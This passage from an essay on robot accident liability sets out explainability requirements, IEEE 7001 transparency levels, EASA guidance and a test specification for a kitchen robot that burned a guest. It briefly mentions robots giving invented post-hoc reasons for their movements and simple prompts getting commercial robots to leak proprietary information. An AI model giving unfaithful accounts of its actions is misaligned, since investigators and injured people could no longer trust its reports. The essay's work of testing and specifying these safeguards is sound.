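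The companies also have to divide the cost of compensation between themselves. Under the directive, the woman can claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the supplier of a defective network. Whichever pays can try to recover money from the other, but national law governs that dispute, and the directive's presumptions are for people claiming compensation for the injury. To recover from the supplier, the maker would probably have to prove that the network, not its own camera placement, caused the turn. If no expert can tell, the company that paid first may have to bear the whole cost. A maker can agree in advance not to seek money from a small software company, which avoids the dispute but leaves the maker with the cost.

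Prevention is the most important reason to keep looking for explanations, even under strict liability. A maker that must pay for every injury has a financial reason to find and fix the cause only if the injuries cost it more than the repair. If ten burns a year cost the maker €20,000 each and a redesign costs €2 million, the payments would take ten years to equal the cost of the redesign. Even a maker that fixes its robot has little reason to tell competitors whose robots may have the same fault.

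Injured people also want more than money. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how, in their view, Tesla had deceived them.

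## Turning the legal duty into an engineering specification

The legal duties on robot makers mostly use words such as "clear", "meaningful" and "understandable". An engineer who copies them into a specification ends up with something like "the robot shall be explainable", which nobody can test because it does not specify who needs the explanation, what it should be about, or what result would count as a failure. The kitchen robot's maker could produce a heat map and claim to have met the requirement, while the guest's expert could dispute this because they asked for a replay and did not get one.

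Real requirements often have this problem. Developers interviewed for *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) pointed to vague wording, missing test criteria and too little detail.

### A form with blanks to fill in

It is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability, as Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. They wanted engineers to be able to specify it, check it and eventually certify it. The form that goes with this work is:

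System S must be explainable to target group G, in context C, with respect to X, by means M.

X is the aspect that needs explaining. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) states that the means M can be the system itself, another system or a human expert. It also points out that something or someone must be able to produce the explanation, not just that one exists in theory. In theory, the kitchen robot's weights fully explain the swing, but nobody can turn them into an answer.

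For the kitchen accident, an engineer could specify that after a spill or a contact injury (context), the robot's log and the maker's archived software (means) must enable an independent investigator (target group) to establish why the arm swung left and did not stop (aspect). This is much better than requiring the robot to be "explainable", but it still needs a criterion for deciding whether the robot passes.

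*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) divides the form into smaller requirements, including that the system can produce an explanation, that the target group can understand it, and that it is correct, meaning that it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. A maker might meet the correctness requirement for the safety monitor. But nobody has a provably correct model of a vision-language-action model (VLA) or of a kitchen, so the maker has to test the correctness of the VLA's explanations by experiment.

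Engineers usually class explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality of the whole system, like reliability. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) describe it as an emerging requirement of this kind. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, argue for treating it as a function, something the system does. For accidents, functions are easier to test. For example, a laboratory can tip a pan and check whether the robot saved the last seven seconds of images. A specification still needs both kinds of requirement, because whether an injured guest understands the resulting account is a matter of quality.

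### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to make transparency measurable. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the broader public, people who validate or certify systems, investigators, and expert advisers in litigation or administrative actions. A score of 0 means no transparency.

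*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that became the standard. The table gives the paper's shortened version of the investigators' levels for robots. The lawyers' levels come from the paper's worked example, which stops at level 4.

| Level | Accident investigators | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back | The company has certified quality management |
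| 2 | A log gives the date and time of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | The company has carried out an ethical risk assessment |
| 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The company has processes for ethical governance |
| 4 | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions | The company keeps complete audit trails of all this |
| 5 | The designers also give investigators tools to visualise the log | – |

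To score a system, an assessor checks whether each property is demonstrably present. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot cannot reach level 4 without meeting level 3, but a maker can give users an interactive guide (level 2) without a printed manual (level 1). The assessor gives the system a separate score for each group, with supporting evidence, but no overall score. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a decent user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a statement of compliance on its own misleading, and want a risk assessment to determine which levels a product needs.

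A company can use the same levels to specify a product before designing it. In an invented example, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators. It explains that it went no higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, a home robot with a learned controller should probably meet levels 4 and 5.

Checking only whether a feature is present is also the main weakness of the levels. The draft describes the recorder in very general terms, so a log with one motor reading every two seconds could pass level 2 and miss the whole kitchen accident. A maker could claim level 4 by having a language model invent reasons after each movement. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, but the levels include no test for honesty.

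The levels for lawyers cover company paperwork, so the maker could score 4 even if the guest's lawyer had no idea why the arm swung. The lawyer could, however, also use what investigators receive. The guest falls under the public and bystanders, whose levels cover recognising that a machine is a robot and knowing what data it collects. Those levels would not entitle the guest to an explanation of the burn.

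### Assessments of real robots

About five years after the standard came out, there appears to be no published 7001 score for a real robot. The best-known score is for RoboTED, an imaginary talking teddy bear. Winfield and colleagues gave it level 1 for the public, both levels 1 and 2 for users, and level 2 for certifiers, investigators and lawyers. An earlier risk assessment had found that the toy had no event log, which made it nearly impossible to investigate an accident, so they scored it as if the designers had added one.

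Researchers have used parts of the approach on real machines. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used 7001 to design what a service robot told non-experts through speech, gestures and signs, but did not score the robot against the standard. The experiment included a deliberately failed handover that was not clearly anyone's fault. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues used British Standard 8611 to carry out the kind of ethical risk assessment that 7001 counts towards level 2 for lawyers.

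The closest thing to a set of comparable results comes from Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*. They found 7001 too thin on explanations, and particularly on whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning. Their own scoresheet asks how reliable the explanations are and why, which kinds of question the system can answer, and whether it answers them automatically. They applied it to six systems, including these four:

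| System | Are its explanations reliable? | Who or what produces them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile service robot that serves coffee | Yes, they come directly from the planner's log | Developers, by hand |
| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Yes, they come from logs | The system |
| Taxi scheduler with planning and learned parts | Yes for the planner; the deep-learning part has none | Developers, by hand |
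| ChatGPT recommending travel activities | Nothing ensures that they are | The system |

ChatGPT answered a wide range of questions, better than Winikoff and colleagues had expected, which is why a reliability score is needed. The coffee robot has the opposite problem. Its records contain the answers to most questions, but only its developers can extract them. If the kitchen robot were built that way, the guest would depend on the maker's staff for answers. The taxi scheduler is most like the kitchen robot, because it combines a readable part with a learned part that provides no explanation.

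Only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet, so nobody knows whether two assessors would agree. They also chose not to require a recorder, because a system can explain itself without one. This is a poor rule for a machine that someone may switch off, clean and update within days of it injuring a person, although the reasoning may hold for a travel chatbot.

They do suggest a good test of reliability. An assessor looks for two situations where the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only things that both have in common. For example, if a robot says it swung left because a person was nearby, but it stops in another scene where a person is equally near, its explanation leaves out whatever made the difference.

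### Aviation's separate objectives for operators and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations by when people need them. Its concept paper on machine learning puts "development & post-ops" explainability under AI assurance and "operational" explainability under human factors.

Operational explanations are for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They have to be clear, arrive while there is still time to act, and help the person judge whether to rely on the system's output. Development and post-operations explanations are for everyone else who needs to understand the system, including engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. A company applying for approval has to identify these people and their needs, and provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

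EASA's texts are still changing. The second issue of the concept paper dates from March 2024, and EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. A separate proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It starts with the parts of aviation that the EU's AI Act singles out, though EASA wants the framework to be extendable to other parts. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. EASA says the amount of information should suit the safety and operational context.

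A home robot also needs separate tools for its owner and for investigators, because an "explain" button designed for the owner would be nearly useless to an investigator, and a replay package would not help an owner deal with oil on the floor.

### A specification for the kitchen robot

The table turns questions about the kitchen accident into requirements that a laboratory could test before the robot goes on sale. All the thresholds are illustrative. No law or standard sets them, and a regulator would need trial data to choose better ones.

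| Question | Record needed | Test | Illustrative pass mark | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what order did things happen? | Times of sensor readings and commands, and every clock correction | A laboratory creates a flash and a tap that several sensors detect at once | Sensor times agree within 10 milliseconds, and the clock stays within 0.2 seconds of true time | Maker |
| Why did the arm swing left? | Everything that a replay needs | The laboratory replays 300 randomly chosen movements from the log | In all 300, the commanded hand position stays within 5 millimetres of the logged one | Maker |
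| Did version 4.2 make the difference? | Both versions, and the simulator with its settings | The laboratory simulates 30 logged pan movements under the version that made them | The simulated hand stays within 3 centimetres of its real path in at least 28 | Maker |
| Why did the arm not stop? | The safety monitor's detections, distances, limits and stop commands | A dummy crosses the arm's path 100 times while separate cameras measure the distance | The log contains every decision, and its distances are within 5 centimetres in at least 95 crossings | Maker |
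| Did the robot's written reason affect the movement? | The text, images and random seed | A faithfulness test on 200 scenes where the reason should matter | In at least 180, changing the meaning shifts the hand 10 centimetres more than a paraphrase does | Supplier of the network |
| Has anyone altered the log? | Signed hashes, with copies held elsewhere | The laboratory edits, deletes or cuts off records in 100 copies | The checking software detects all 100 | Supplier of the recorder |
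| Can an outsider get the evidence? | The accident recording and the archived software | An independent body requests both without warning | The recording arrives within 24 hours, and a working replay within 10 working days | Maker |
| Can the guest understand what happened? | The plain-language account | 100 people read accounts of staged failures with known causes | At least 88 identify the cause, and no more than 5 blame someone who could not have prevented it | Maker, using an independent laboratory |

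Each row names one responsible party, because companies that share a duty can each assume another is handling it. The maker can still pass duties on by contract. If it needs random seeds from the network's supplier, it should get the supplier to agree to provide them before buying the network.

The clock limits come from the speed of the accident. In 10 milliseconds, a hand moving at half a metre per second covers 5 millimetres. A clock that drifts by 50 parts per million gains or loses 0.18 seconds in an hour, so a robot that corrects its clock hourly can stay within 0.2 seconds. A robot that loses its internet connection for a day could be off by more than four seconds, so it must also log every correction. The ethical black box draft by Winfield and colleagues specifies timestamps to the millisecond, but a timestamp that precise can still be several seconds wrong.

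If all 300 replays succeed, at least 99 per cent of the robot's movements would very probably replay correctly. The 5-millimetre allowance covers small rounding differences that could arise if the original type of processor is no longer available. This test uses recorded images, so it shows only that the laboratory can reproduce the robot's decisions, and the simulator needs a separate test.

A robot that fails the faithfulness test could still move pans safely, so it does not have to be kept off the market. Its maker, however, should not be allowed to present the text as the reason for a movement.

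In the comprehension test, the laboratory needs about 88 correct answers from 100 people to be reasonably sure that at least 80 per cent of the wider population would understand the cause. If only 80 people identify it, the true share could plausibly be between 71 and 87 per cent. The message that misled people about the empty screw bin would have failed with 38 per cent.

A satisfaction survey would not serve the same purpose, because people can find an explanation transparent even when it is wrong. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a validated questionnaire in English, German and Italian on how explainable, legible and predictable a robot seems. It would be useful for comparing two designs, but it measures perceived transparency.

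The maker also has to repeat tests after updates. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI, includes the risk that transparency methods or requirements change over time. After an update to the network, for example, the maker should repeat the replay and faithfulness tests, but need not repeat the tampering test if the recorder is unchanged.

### Conflicts, and who should pay

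Some of these requirements make the robot worse in other ways, such as by reducing privacy. The hypothetical hospital vacuum cleaner avoids this problem because its log contains no personal data. The kitchen robot's log has to contain some, since an investigator needs a record of where the guest was standing. Explanations can also reveal private information. Winfield and colleagues note that RoboTED's explanations might disclose details about the child who owned it.

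Visitors bear most of this loss of privacy, although they did not buy the robot and may not know that it records. The maker should therefore pay for encryption, deletion of everything outside the short recording window, and an independent body that holds a share of the key. The injured guest should not have to pay that body to open the log.

Security conflicts with easy access. Perlo and colleagues warn that bad actors in governments or companies could access a robot's private data streams and monitor its users' movements, and a log that is easy to read would help them. The 24-hour limit in the table is a compromise that leaves time to check who is asking. Letting anyone with a cable read the log immediately would be faster, but much too risky in a home. The maker should bear the cost of securing the connection, because only the maker can do it properly.

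To protect trade secrets, the supplier of the network should pay for supervised replays on its own computers, since secrecy benefits the supplier and a copy would serve the claimant just as well. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which simple prompts got commercial robots to disclose proprietary information, so a robot that freely answers questions about its decisions could leak more than a supervised replay would.

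Testing costs fall hardest on small makers. If a laboratory charges $300,000 to run every test in the specification, that adds $30 to the price of each robot for a maker that sells 10,000, but $3,000 for one that sells 100, which is 15 per cent of the price of a $20,000 robot. A regulator could let small makers share a laboratory's simulator or postpone the comprehension test. It should not excuse them from recording, which costs little and can't be done after the accident. Buyers will pay most of the bill through higher prices. This is fairer than leaving it with injured people, who would have to hire experts to reconstruct what the robot didn't record.

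Explanations can also slow a robot down. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to write a reason before each movement, a robot hand already moving at half a metre per second travels another 10 centimetres before it responds. The stop function should never wait for the explanation or the recorder. If the maker has to slow the arm to leave time for explaining and recording, the owner waits a little longer for it to carry pans, which seems acceptable because the owner is the one who benefits from the robot.

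### Why not simply require proof of safety?

One objection to this expense is that the money might prevent more burns if the maker spent it on a better safety monitor. People take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials show that they work. On this view, a robot that burns fewer people than human cooks do is a good robot, whether or not anyone can explain its movements. An explanation requirement could even push makers towards a simpler controller that is easier to explain but spills more oil.

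Aviation regulators accept part of this reasoning. Under EASA's September paper, an AI tool that an approved organisation uses in its work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on those outputs without such checks. The paper is about tools, not flight controls, but the idea applies fairly well to robots. If a separate, well-tested monitor approved every sweep of a hot pan, there would be less need to explain why the VLA proposed it.

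Proving that outcomes are safe, however, takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot burns someone less than once in a million pan movements, the maker needs about three million movements without a burn. With 10,000 robots each moving two pans a day, that takes 150 days. Version 4.2 was three days old when it burned the guest. Even a fleet of that size would have moved only 60,000 pans by then, and 60,000 movements without a burn cannot rule out a burn rate of one in 20,000. The maker could count the years of experience with older versions only if it showed, through replays or similar tests, that the new version behaves in much the same way.

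A good overall safety record also cannot establish what caused a particular injury. Suppose robots cause ten burns in ten million pan movements and people would have caused twenty. A regulator has good reason to allow the robots. But three of the ten burns might come from one faulty update, and the overall burn rate doesn't identify which three. It also doesn't show who now bears the risk. Owners might suffer far fewer burns while guests, who never chose to stand near a robot, suffer more.

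Statistics can help with a single case if they compare the right things, such as spill rates under versions 4.1 and 4.2 in the same conditions. But someone first has to know which version was running, where the guest stood and what the cameras showed, and that information has to come from the robot that caused the burn.

A regulator could therefore reasonably accept good outcome data before sale without asking the maker to explain every movement the network might make. It should still require the recorder, because a fleet's safety record contains no evidence about why a particular robot burned the guest that evening.
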